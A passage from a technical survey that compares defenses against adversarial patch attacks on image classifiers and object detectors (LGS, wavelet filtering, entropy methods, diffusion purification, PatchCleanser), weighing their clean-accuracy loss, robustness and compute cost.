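g = (|∇x| − min |∇x|) / (max |∇x| − min |∇x|).

The filtered image is

T(x) = x · (1 − λg),

where LGS limits λg to at most 1. With λ = 2.3, every pixel whose g is at least 1/2.3, or about 0.43, turns black.

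This formula damages ordinary objects if it is applied everywhere. Naseer and colleagues therefore divide the gradient map into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels and set g to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less, so only strongly textured blocks change. LGS at λ = 2.3 and JPEG at quality 40 reduce clean accuracy by almost the same amount, but accuracy with the 2% patch is 70.9% for LGS and 37.1% for JPEG. Increasing λ from 1.5 to 2.3 lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raises accuracy against the larger patch by 13.7 points, so the stronger setting is better if attacks are at all likely.

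Accuracy with LGS is nearly the same on clean images (71.05%) as on images with the small patch (70.90%). The rescaling may be part of the reason, because it always gives the sharpest edge in an image g = 1, even if that edge belongs to a natural object. When a patch has the sharpest edge, the g values of everything else shrink, so LGS leaves more of the natural texture unchanged.

Digital watermarking, an older defense that Naseer and colleagues also tested, fails more obviously on clean images. It finds the region that most influences the classifier and processes it before classification. That region is usually the patch if the image has been attacked, and the object otherwise. Accuracy was 52.8% on clean images, compared with 67.7% on images with a 2% patch.

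LGS needs a few arithmetic operations per pixel and no neural network of its own, so it should be fast, although published timings differ widely. Its protection is less certain. BPDA succeeded on 18% of images in Naseer and colleagues' test, but later adaptive attacks on object detectors were far more effective.

### Wavelets

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) looks for strong patterns at several scales. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, use the Haar wavelet, which needs only additions and subtractions within blocks of 2×2 pixels. If the top row of a block is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the wavelet computes three differences,

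(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2 and (a + d − b − c)/2,

and one sum, (a + b + c + d)/2. The sums form a picture with half the width and half the height, and the next level repeats the calculation on it. Each level handles a quarter as many pixels as the one before, so three levels take only about 1.3 times the work of one.

At each level i, ASD combines the three differences into a single strength, averages it over 3×3 neighbours and marks the places where the average exceeds 2^(i−1) × 0.17. The threshold doubles with each level because the values in a flat area also double. ASD then blurs every region marked at any level and leaves the other pixels unchanged.

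At the coarser levels, the outline of a small, distant person can look like a suspicious pattern, and ASD may blur the whole person. To guard against this, the full version runs the detector on the original image and on copies filtered with one, two and three levels, then merges the four lists of boxes with non-maximum suppression.

Zhang and colleagues timed both versions with Faster R-CNN on an RTX 3080 desktop graphics card. For comparison, they also timed FD-JPEG, a variant of JPEG designed to protect neural networks. They attacked each defense with the patch from Thys and colleagues, re-optimised with knowledge of that defense.

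| Filter | Detector passes | Time per image | Relative overhead | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 22.5 ms | 1.00 | 55.46% |
| FD-JPEG | 1 | 28.2 ms | 1.25 | 52.59% |
| ASD, one filtered copy | 1 | 23.3 ms | 1.04 | 78.91% |
| ASD, four copies | 4 | 56.8 ms | 2.52 | 88.00% |

One filtered copy increases the running time by 3.6% and AP under attack by 23.45 points. The four-copy version takes 2.5 times as long as the bare detector and adds a further 9.09 points. Four passes in sequence would take 90 ms, so the GPU probably processes the copies partly in parallel. FD-JPEG is 25.3% slower than the bare detector and protects slightly less than using no filter.

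The single copy in the table uses three wavelet levels, but two levels worked better in Zhang and colleagues' ablation, with an AP of 81.46%. The other three passes gain 6.5 points over the two-level copy, instead of 9.1 over the three-level one. For a live camera, the single copy looks like a much better choice because it could process about 43 frames per second on this card, compared with only 18 for the full version.

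All these timings are for a detector that had already gone through adversarial training. ASD adds little run time, but it depends on this training, and the table leaves out the compute the training takes. With an ordinary Faster R-CNN, an adaptive attack reduced AP to 58.78%. The attacker kept all pixel values in the patch within 0.085 of mid-grey, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a pattern whose values stay within ε of a constant has a strength of at most 2^i × ε at level i. For ε = 0.085, this bound equals ASD's threshold of 2^(i−1) × 0.17, so ASD never marks the inside of such a patch.

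On clean INRIA-Person images, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored 96.12% AP with the ASD filter and 95.96% without it. Zhang and colleagues ran the other filters on the same images. The table gives each detector's AP without a filter and the drop, in points, that each filter caused.

| | Faster R-CNN, ordinary | Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | FCOS, adversarially trained | YOLOv8, adversarially trained |
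|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AP, no filter | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.9% | 66.3% |
| FD-JPEG | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| LGS | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Jedi | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| ASD | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 1.6 |

FD-JPEG, the only filter here that alters the whole image, lowers clean accuracy by at least five points with every detector. ASD's small gains could be due to chance on a test set of this size. Keeping the original image among the four copies probably helps, since anyone the detector finds in it usually stays in the merged list.

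The adversarially trained YOLOv8 is a much weaker detector even before filtering, and every filter reduces its accuracy more. Its detections of people may start with lower confidence, so that a small loss of detail pushes more of them below the threshold.

ASD lowered the main COCO score by 2.5 points, from 37.4% to 34.9%. Blurring may hide small objects, and merging four lists of boxes may add false detections or discard real objects that are close together.

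### Jedi

Jedi, which Tarchoun and colleagues published in 2023, looks for areas of high entropy. The entropy of a small window is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where p_k is the share of pixels in the window that have the value k. A patch of blue sky has low entropy because most of its pixels are alike, and an adversarial patch usually has high entropy because its pixel values vary so much. So do foliage, gravel and crowds.

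*SpaNN* (2025), which introduces a rival defense, lists Jedi's steps. Jedi computes an entropy map of the whole image and removes everything below a threshold derived from the entropy of clean images. An autoencoder then turns the scattered remains into a more complete outline of the patch. Jedi inpaints the outlined region and passes the repaired image to the classifier. In the version that *SpaNN* describes, the classifier also labels the original image, which adds a second forward pass to every frame, and a difference between the two labels raises an alarm.

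The search for high entropy takes far longer than a wavelet filter. Fu and colleagues measured an average of 0.32 seconds for a 256×256 image. A 640×640 frame has 6.25 times as many pixels, so it might take two seconds.

Estimates of how much Jedi lowers clean accuracy conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP on INRIA-Person by 3.5 points, but Jing and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.5 points in *False Positives Matter*, with the same detector type and dataset. Jedi also gave more protection in Zhang and colleagues' test, where it raised AP under attack by 27 points, compared with about 2 points on similar patches in Jing and colleagues' test. The most likely explanation is that Jedi marked much more of each image in one set-up than in the other, so a small drop in clean AP should be read together with the protection measured in the same test.

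Even with the more cautious set-up, 80% of the pixels that Jedi marked in pictures with a flower-like patch were harmless, and it found only 5% of the patches.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images, and it generates a new picture by starting from noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues designed in 2022 against faint changes spread over the whole image, uses such a model as a filter. It first mixes the image x with random noise ε,

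x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where a smaller ᾱ means more noise. The model then removes the noise step by step, in the hope that the attack disappears with it.

No amount of noise works well against a patch. Patches are large and strong, so noise that destroys them also destroys the objects in the image. Wei and colleagues found that the patch survived at 50% of the full noise schedule or less, and that the image's overall structure suffered at 70% or more.

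Two later methods use diffusion to locate the patch and then redraw only that region. DiffPAD, from Fu and colleagues, shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height and has the diffusion model restore the lost detail. The restored image differs most from the original where the patch was. DiffPAD estimates the patch's size from these differences, finds the square that contains the most of them, and repaints it. Fu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images.

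| Defense | What it alters | Drop with ConvNeXt (points) | Drop with Swin-V2 (points) | Time per 256×256 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | whole image | 6.6 | 6.4 | not given |
| DiffPure | whole image | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.59 s |
| SAC | marked region | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.27 s |
| Jedi | marked region | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.32 s |
| DiffPAD | marked region | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.45 s |

The two methods that alter the whole image lose the most clean accuracy, although one is a simple compression routine and the other a large generative model. The other three mostly differ by too little to rank them on 1,000 images. When Fu and colleagues removed DiffPAD's locating step and gave ConvNeXt the fully restored image, accuracy under attack was 70.7%, compared with 82.3% for the complete method, so it helps to keep the original pixels wherever possible.

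DIFFender, by Wei and colleagues, uses a diffusion model that follows text prompts. It adds noise to the image and predicts the clean picture twice in a single step, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. The two predictions differ most at the patch. DIFFender averages three such comparisons, turns the result into a mask and enlarges it slightly. The same model then repaints the masked region using the full sequence of steps. Wei and colleagues tune the prompts on only eight attacked images, so training takes very little compute.

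With DIFFender, Inception-v3 still correctly classified 91.4% of the clean images it had classified correctly without the defense, and the transformer Swin-S 93.8%. When Wei and colleagues blacked out the masked region instead of repainting it, the figure for Inception-v3 was only 86.3%. An image with an empty mask would still have been classified correctly, so DIFFender must have masked part of at least 13.7% of these clean images, unless another step such as resizing caused some of the errors. Repainting repairs much of the damage from these false alarms, but it is also the slow step.

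Clean accuracy can fall much more on images unlike the diffusion model's training data. Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender on 128 infrared pictures of pedestrians, all of which YOLOv3 handled without missing anyone when no defense was used. With the original DIFFender, the detector missed people in 42.2% of the pictures, compared with 7.0% after they adapted the prompts to infrared images. Night-time surveillance often relies on infrared, so an operator would need to check clean accuracy on infrared images before installing a diffusion model trained mostly on daylight photographs.

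### Counting denoising steps

Each denoising step is one forward pass of the diffusion network, so

purification time ≈ number of steps × time per step.

DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds to run 20 steps that locate the patch and 20 that repaint it, or about 61 ms per step, including any fixed overhead. At that rate, DiffPure's 8.59 seconds would cover about 140 steps. DiffPAD skips the repainting if the restored image is close enough to the original, which should roughly halve its time on most clean frames, to about 1.2 seconds.

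Fu and colleagues count two rounds of diffusion for DiffPAD and at least four for DIFFender, but rounds are a poor measure of cost because they differ in length. DIFFender's search consists of three comparisons with two single-step predictions each, or six passes. If repainting takes T steps and the locator raises an alarm on a share f of clean frames, the average is

6 + f × T passes per clean frame.

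With T = 50, a typical setting for such models, and f = 13.7%, this comes to about 13 passes, compared with 56 on an attacked frame. DIFFender may therefore need fewer passes than DiffPAD on clean images and more under attack. At 61 ms each, 13 passes would take 0.8 seconds, but DIFFender uses a different network, so the actual time may differ.

Running time falls in proportion to the number of steps, so cutting DiffPAD from 40 steps to 8 would reduce its time to about half a second. Distillation cuts the steps further by training a second network to produce in one or a few steps what the first produces in many. One step to locate the patch and one to repaint it would take 0.12 seconds, or about eight frames per second, not counting the classifier or detector. The repainting would probably be worse, since Wei and colleagues note that single-step predictions are somewhat blurry. Blur does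 little harm when two predictions are only being compared, so distillation suits locating the patch better than repainting it.

A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms per frame, and a single DiffPAD denoising step takes 61 ms, so reducing the number of steps is not enough. If Faster R-CNN takes 22.5 ms, as on Zhang and colleagues' card, two denoising steps would have to fit into the remaining 11 ms. Each would have to run about eleven times faster than DiffPAD's. That would take distillation and either a much smaller diffusion network or a much lower image resolution.

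## How do these defenses compare when run on the same detectors?

Papers that introduce defenses use different detectors, images and patches, so their results for clean accuracy and compute are hard to rank. Two studies compare defenses more fairly. Zheng and colleagues tested nine empirical defenses on the same eleven detectors with the same patches. Wu and colleagues tested fewer defenses on one main detector, but scored all 80 COCO object classes instead of only people. Both teams found that SAC barely affects clean accuracy, but they reported very different speeds for LGS, probably because they implemented it differently.

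### Eleven detectors and 94 patches

Zheng and colleagues took 1,000 images of people from the INRIA-Person and COCO test sets and padded or resized them to 416×416 pixels. They then made 94 patches. Eight attack methods, each run against all eleven detectors, produced 88, and five other methods, each run against one or two detectors, produced the remaining six. The full collection has 1,000 images per patch, or 94,000 in total.

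In the hiding tests, every labelled person wears a patch. The attacker has full access to the detector but doesn't know about the defense. The score is AP for the class "person", counting boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. Three of the eight main attacks are versions of one method, T-SEA, so the averages give it a lot of weight. Only two of the eight produce natural-looking patches.

The table combines these results with the clean scores from Zheng and colleagues' supplement. Scores are averages over the eleven detectors, except in the "lowest AP" column, which gives the worst result across all combinations of detector and attack.

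| Defense | Clean AP | Drop (points) | AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70% | – | 30.74% | – | – |
| NutNet | 89.41% | 3.29 | 76.53% | 55.79% | 71 ms |
| PAD | 91.41% | 1.29 | 76.12% | 40.99% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 92.68% | 0.02 | 75.94% | 46.93% | 459 ms |
| LGS | 86.64% | 6.06 | 71.58% | 29.55% | 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69% | 0.01 | 63.12% | 26.59% | 62 ms |
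| SAC | 92.70% | 0.00 | 60.88% | 20.62% | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 87.86% | 4.84 | 58.85% | 18.96% | 3.4 s |
| Z-Mask | 90.99% | 1.71 | 56.71% | 6.43% | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | 86.55% | 6.15 | 56.23% | 11.98% | over 1 s |

Without a defense, the patches lower AP by 62 points. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each recover almost three quarters of that loss, SAC about half and DIFFender about two fifths. The top three are within 0.6 points of each other, too close to rank them on protection, but they differ far more in clean accuracy and speed.

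### Which defenses have no advantage?

SAC has higher clean AP, higher AP with patches and a lower time per image than DIFFender, Jedi and Z-Mask. NutNet and NAPGuard each beat LGS on the same three measures. On these figures, an operator would have no reason to choose DIFFender, Jedi, Z-Mask or LGS.

PAD is not on this list only because it scores 0.18 points higher than NAPGuard under attack. Its clean AP is 1.27 points lower, and it takes more than 60 times as long.

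That leaves SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet. Ad-YOLO takes 18 ms more per image than SAC and scores 2.2 points higher in AP under attack. NutNet takes only 9 ms more than Ad-YOLO and scores another 13.4 points higher, but its clean AP is 3.3 points lower. NAPGuard protects about as well as NutNet with almost no loss of clean AP, but it takes six times as long.

NAPGuard could probably run much faster. Its small patch detector should need only a fraction of the 459 ms, and much of the rest may come from the run-time filter, which could be removed, or from how the code runs. If NAPGuard ran as fast as NutNet, it would be the better choice for most of these detectors.

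DIFFender's low rank is less certain than the other defenses' ranks because its published code was incomplete, and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild the missing parts from the DIFFender paper. The original implementation might perform better, though it would still be slow.

### Accurate masks and good protection

NAPGuard's masks match the true patches far better than NutNet's. Zheng and colleagues measured the IoU between the covered pixels and the true patch pixels, pooled over all test images. For T-SEA patches, it was 77.2% for NAPGuard and 18.1% for NutNet. Yet NutNet had the lowest attack success rate of the nine defenses.

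When every person in the picture wears a patch, covering too much reduces detection less than covering too little. If NutNet covers the patch and some of the pavement, the detector can still find the person. On a clean image, the extra covering has no benefit, and Zheng and colleagues link the clean-accuracy losses of NutNet and LGS to their tendency to treat background as patches. Low overlap between the covered area and the patch can also mean that a defense covers too little, as SAC often does, so overlap alone doesn't predict the clean-accuracy loss.

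### Results for each detector

The averages hide large differences between detectors. SAC caused no measurable drop in clean AP with any detector, and the largest drop for Ad-YOLO or NAPGuard was 0.13 points. The table gives the drops, in points, for the other six defenses.

| Detector | Clean AP, no defense | PAD | Z-Mask | NutNet | Jedi | LGS | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 82.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
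| YOLOv3 | 96.9% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 94.4% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 94.9% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.6% | 5.0 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 11.3 |
| SSD | 81.3% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| CenterNet | 92.1% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| RetinaNet | 96.0% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.2% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
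| Faster R-CNN | 96.9% | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| DDETR | 92.2% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 15.9 |

Averaged over these six defenses, the drop is 7.0 points for DDETR, a transformer detector of the DETR family, and 6.1 for YOLOv7, but only 2.1 for Faster R-CNN and 2.2 for Mask R-CNN. The two R-CNN detectors work in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain an object and then classifying each one. This may make them less sensitive to a hole elsewhere in the picture, although other differences between the detectors could also explain the gap.

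Averages across detectors can hide cases where a defense does harm, as with YOLOv7. With no defense, YOLOv7 has an AP of 65.1% under attack, the highest of the eleven detectors. NutNet lowers this to 63.7% and lowers clean AP from 95.6% to 87.2%. DIFFender also lowers both. NAPGuard raises AP under attack to 77.7% without reducing clean AP.

On DDETR, NutNet protects better against patches than NAPGuard but loses more clean accuracy. Patches reduce the undefended detector to 4.6% AP. NutNet raises this to 66.6% and loses 6.0 points on clean images, while NAPGuard raises it to 57.8% and loses 0.13 points.

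NAPGuard has the highest AP under attack on five of the eleven detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. All eleven detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so an operator with a newer detector would need to repeat the clean test before relying on this ranking.

### Why SAC loses nothing

SAC's clean AP matches the undefended AP to two decimal places on all eleven detectors, presumably because SAC seldom marks anything on a clean image.

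SAC also rarely marks natural-looking patches, so it gives almost no protection against them. The GNAP attack uses an image generator to make patches that look like a dog. Under this attack, AP was 73.48% without a defense and 73.47% with SAC, and SAC's masks had only a 0.07% overlap with the patches. Against DM-NAP, which makes similar patches with a diffusion model, SAC raised AP by only 0.19 points. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which introduced DM-NAP, also found that these patches get past SAC and suggested that this may be because SAC was trained on noise-like patches.

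Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining SAC on their own, more varied patches. AP against GNAP rose from 70.0% to 76.9% on their held-out test images. AP against AdvCloak, an attack they had left out of the training data, rose much more, from 4.2% to 71.3%. The clean AP of 92.70% was measured with the original SAC, and a retrained version that recognizes more kinds of patch might raise more false alarms.

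NAPGuard loses almost no clean accuracy and still locates patches. It alters clean images almost as little as SAC does, but it covers most of the patch area in the T-SEA images. NAPGuard was trained on rectangular patches and marks patches with rectangular boxes, and Zheng and colleagues found that it protects less well against irregular ones.

### Other attacks and printed patches

The leading defenses also do well against an appearing attack, where a lower AP is better because it means the detector mistakes fewer patches for people. On YOLOv2, the AP of these false people was 35.4% without a defense. NutNet and PAD reduced it to zero, NAPGuard to 1.0% and SAC to 18.2%. Ad-YOLO only reduced it to 35.1%, because it learned to recognize both people and patches and labelled the patch a person.

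Adding patches to the scene lowers AP only slightly. When Zheng and colleagues increased the number of T-SEA patches from one to three, AP with Faster R-CNN fell from 86.1% to 81.4% for NutNet, from 85.9% to 81.4% for NAPGuard, and from 67.4% to 61.4% for SAC.

They also printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at distances of three to nine metres, under five light levels and from many angles. The defenses did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Most methods that did well on digital patches also did well on printed ones. PAD was the exception, and many other defenses did better than it on printed patches because of its false alarms on people.

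### The same question with all 80 COCO classes

People are fairly large and easy to find in many of these pictures. Wu and colleagues' test is harder because it also includes small objects such as cups, books and distant traffic lights. They ran each defense in its original configuration in front of YOLO-small, on 640×640 images. The last column gives the time per image as a multiple of the undefended detector's.

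| Defense | Precision | Recall | mAP, IoU 0.5 | mAP, IoU 0.5–0.95 | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 51.5% | 56.2% | 37.1% | 1.0 |
| SAC | 66.7% | 51.3% | 55.8% | 36.9% | 5.6 |
| JPEG | 65.6% | 49.2% | 53.7% | 34.8% | 6.7 |
| LGS | 61.3% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 30.1% | 1.1 |

SAC lowers mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by 0.4 points, JPEG by 2.5 and LGS by 9.0. With LGS, the detector misses about 15% of the objects it would otherwise have found, and a larger share of its remaining detections are wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LGS distorting the image. LGS filters strongly textured areas, which in a crowded COCO scene include many real objects.

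In this test, SAC is faster than JPEG and has higher clean accuracy, while LGS is by far the fastest and least accurate. Wu and colleagues' own continuous defense, which runs ten varied detectors alongside the original, reaches 54.1% mAP and takes 13.1 times as long as the original detector alone.

SAC's small clean loss is again a poor predictor of how well it works under attack. An attack called SysAdv succeeded on 72.8% of stop-sign frames when YOLO-small had no defense. Wu and colleagues report that realistic patches with irregular outlines can defeat SAC, which mainly looks for square patches with fine noise. If SAC marks nothing on a sign with such a patch, the detector receives the attacked image unchanged, and the frame still takes 5.6 times the normal computing time. Smooth textures, meanwhile, can get past LGS.

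### Is LGS fast or slow?

LGS takes 832 ms per image in Zheng and colleagues' test, nearly 19 times slower than SAC. In Wu and colleagues' test, it adds only 10% to the detector's time, or about 1.5 ms on their embedded computer, where YOLO-small takes 14.9 ms.

The difference probably comes from how LGS was programmed. A GPU can process all of LGS's overlapping blocks at once, while code that visits them one by one on a CPU can take hundreds of times longer. Image size can't explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues' images have 2.4 times as many pixels.

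A third set of timings supports the lower figure. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) introduces a defense that detects attacks by adding its own randomized patches to the image. This defense takes about 0.1 seconds or less per image, and LGS and SAC were faster in some of the tests. The 832 ms figure therefore seems specific to one implementation, and an operator could expect LGS to add almost no processing time.

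This weakens the case against LGS in the eleven-detector comparison. At 1.5 ms, LGS would be the fastest of the nine defenses, so neither NutNet nor NAPGuard would beat it on all three measures. It would still lose more clean AP than any other defense except DIFFender.

### How much accuracy does LGS lose?

Zheng and colleagues also made LGS fill the areas it marks with a constant colour, as they did with the other defenses, instead of smoothing them. Most current attacks favour patches that are already smooth, so smoothing them again removes too little. Filling the marked areas should remove more of the patch, but also more of any harmless object that LGS marks by mistake.

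The change may explain why Zheng and colleagues measured a clean-accuracy loss of 4.1 points with Faster R-CNN, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.3 with the same type of detector on INRIA-Person. The test images also differ, since Zheng and colleagues included pictures from COCO.

Filling can't fully explain LGS's losses, because Wu and colleagues kept the original smoothing and still measured a 9.0-point loss. The number of classes and the size of the objects must also matter. Relative to the undefended score, the loss was 6.5% for people in Zheng and colleagues' test and 16% for all COCO classes in Wu and colleagues'. The 16% figure is more relevant to someone choosing a defense for a vehicle.

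### SAC, NutNet and Jedi

SAC's speeds in the two studies are closer than its rankings suggest. Its relative time of 5.6 on Wu and colleagues' embedded computer is about 83 ms per image, or 69 ms more than the bare detector. Zheng and colleagues measured 44 ms on their smaller images. SAC ranks first in Zheng and colleagues' test mainly because the other defenses are slower, and LGS would probably have beaten it with better code.

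NutNet's developers report a clean-accuracy loss of 0.4%, measured on six detectors, in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*. Zheng and colleagues tested NutNet on five of the same detectors and a close relative of the sixth, and found an average drop of 2.9 points. The choice of detectors therefore explains little of the gap. Different test images or a more sensitive alarm threshold could explain more.

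NutNet's developers also report that it adds 8% to the inference time, which is hard to reconcile with the 71 ms per image that Zheng and colleagues measured. If their timings include the detector, the detector alone must take less than SAC's total of 44 ms, so NutNet adds more than 60%. If their timings exclude the detector, it would have to take almost 0.9 seconds per image for 71 ms to add only 8%, and that is far longer than any YOLO model needs on a modern GPU. NutNet's code includes more than one autoencoder, and Zheng and colleagues used AutoEncoder32, so another version might be faster.

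Jedi's results depend heavily on tuning. It requires estimates of the entropy of clean images and of patches, and Jing and colleagues found the default settings less effective, so they adjusted them for some patches. Zheng and colleagues used the original parameters, which may explain part of Jedi's low score under attack. An operator could measure the entropy of clean images from the camera but wouldn't know the patch in advance, so the untuned result is probably closer to what Jedi would achieve in use. On clean images, Jedi's loss of 3.4 points with Faster R-CNN is close to Zhang and colleagues' 3.5, so the 0.5-point loss in *False Positives Matter* looks optimistic.

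## What does a guarantee cost when the image is masked many times?

The nine defenses in Zheng and colleagues' comparison are all empirical, so a new attack could defeat any of them. A certified defense can rule this out for some images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does so by classifying many copies of the image, each with a different square blacked out. If one of the squares hides the whole patch, the classifier receives the same input as it would have without the attack.

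PatchCleanser works with any image classifier because it changes only the classifier's input. Clean accuracy on ImageNet stays within about one percentage point of the undefended model's, but in the default setting every image takes at least 36 forward passes instead of one.

### A grid of overlapping masks

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so every possible position must lie wholly inside at least one mask. PatchCleanser arranges square masks in an overlapping grid. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks per row, the spacing s and the mask width m are

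s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per row, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The leftmost mask covers pixels 0 to 63. A patch that sticks out to the right of it must start at pixel 33 or later, which is where the next mask begins.

A smaller grid needs fewer passes but larger masks, which hide more of the object.

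| Grid | Mask width | Image hidden by one mask | Passes if all masks agree | Distinct predictions at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 128 pixels | 33% | 4 | 10 |
| 3×3 | 96 pixels | 18% | 9 | 45 |
| 4×4 | 80 pixels | 13% | 16 | 136 |
| 6×6 (default) | 64 pixels | 8% | 36 | 666 |

### Two rounds of predictions

PatchCleanser's procedure, called double masking, has three steps:

1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
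2. If they disagree, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the grid as a second mask, and classify each result. If all these two-mask predictions match the original dissenting prediction, return its label.
3. If no dissenting prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a photograph of a dog "cat". Most masks miss the patch, so most predictions are "cat". The mask that hides the patch gives "dog". A second mask then removes only a little more of an ordinary photograph, so the prediction should stay "dog". A mask that hides half the patch might give "fox", but that label fails the test because one of the second masks hides the whole patch and changes the prediction to "dog".

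### Why correct two-mask predictions prove robustness

PatchCleanser certifies a clean image x with the correct label y if the classifier f satisfies

f(x · m₁ · m₂) = y

for every pair of masks m₁ and m₂, including a mask paired with itself. Now suppose an attacker adds a patch to this image, and let m* be a mask that hides it. Under m*, the attacked image and the clean image are identical. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

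- **All one-mask predictions agree.** The prediction under m* is y, so the agreed label must be y.
- **A dissenting label passes the two-mask test.** A wrong label can't pass, because adding m* as the second mask hides the patch and gives y.
- **The majority label wins by default.** If the majority label were wrong, the prediction under m* would be a dissenting y. It would pass the two-mask test, since every pair of masks gives y on the clean image, and PatchCleanser would already have returned it.

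The proof holds regardless of what is printed on the patch or how much the attacker knows. It applies only if the patch fits inside a mask, so the operator has to choose a maximum patch size in advance.

### How many passes does an image take?

The default grid's worst case of 1,296 passes includes duplicates, because applying mask 3 and then mask 8 gives the same image as applying them in the opposite order. The 36 masks form 630 different pairs, so a program that stores its results needs at most 666 passes, one for each pair and each single mask. At 5.2 ms per pass, ViT-B takes 0.19 seconds for 36 passes and 3.5 seconds for 666.

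On clean images, PatchCleanser averages well above its minimum of 36 classifier passes. In the later PATCHCURE tests, Xiang and colleagues estimated 1,205 billion arithmetic operations per image for PatchCleanser and 17.6 billion for ViT-B alone, so PatchCleanser used the equivalent of about 68 passes. A clean image that PatchCleanser can certify always takes exactly 36, because the classifier is right whichever single mask is applied. If 61% of the images take 36 passes, the rest, on which the classifier is least reliable, must average about 120.

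An appendix to the PatchCleanser paper describes a faster alternative called challenger masking. It takes one masked prediction as the temporary winner and a prediction that disagrees with it as the challenger, then classifies the image with both masks applied. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger becomes the new winner; otherwise it is dropped. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need 36 passes for the initial predictions and at most 35 for the comparisons, for a total of at most 71.

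Challenger masking certifies the same images as double masking, because the mask that hides the patch never loses a comparison on a certified image. Its clean accuracy is slightly lower, because a prediction that disagrees with the majority on a clean image is more likely to win one comparison than to stay the same under all 36 second masks. For a camera that must classify each image by a deadline, cutting the worst case from 666 passes to 71 is probably worth this small loss.

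### Accuracy and speed on ImageNet

PATCHCURE compares two settings of PatchCleanser with an undefended ViT-B on the same A4000 graphics card. It reports certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image.

| | Undefended ViT-B | PatchCleanser, robust setting | PatchCleanser, efficient setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.7% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Certified robust accuracy | 0% | 61.1% | 55.1% |
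| Throughput | 191.7 images/s | 2.1 images/s | 12.5 images/s |
| Latency for one image | 7.5 ms | 460.6 ms | 82.7 ms |
| GPU memory | 361 MB | 2,303 MB | 647 MB |

In its robust setting, PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by only 1.2 points but cuts throughput by a factor of 91. The efficient setting uses about 12 passes per image on average, which suggests a 3×3 grid. It is six times as fast as the robust setting, with clean accuracy 0.5 points lower and certified accuracy 6 points lower. It looks like the better choice for most uses, although 12.5 images per second is still less than half the frame rate of an ordinary camera.

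A smaller classifier also speeds up PatchCleanser. With ResNet-50, it processes 10.6 images per second, about five times as many as with ViT-B. Its clean accuracy is 78.3%, compared with 80.1% for ResNet-50 alone, and its certified accuracy is 53.1%. The efficient ViT-B setting is faster and has higher clean and certified accuracy, so reducing the number of masks works better here than switching to a smaller network.

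In the original PatchCleanser tests, clean accuracy depended little on the size of the mask grid. Xiang and colleagues varied the grid on 5,000 ImageNet images, using an RTX 2080 Ti on which the undefended ViT takes 16.7 ms per image. With 36 masks, the defense took 672.4 ms per image and reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 62.2% certified accuracy. With four masks, in a 2×2 grid, the time fell to 78.8 ms, clean accuracy to 82.7% and certified accuracy to 44.3%. Certification requires the right label even when two masks are applied, and two masks from the 2×2 grid can hide almost two thirds of the image.

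Clean accuracy holds up because PatchCleanser overrides the majority label only when a first mask produces a different label that stays the same under every second mask. On a clean image, this can cause an error if the first mask completely hides a small bird and leaves only the fence it was sitting on, which the classifier then correctly labels as a fence.

Several GPUs could process the masked copies in parallel, since each prediction within a round is independent of the others. This would shorten the wait for each image, but total computation and electricity use would stay about the same.

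### Larger, oblong and multiple patches

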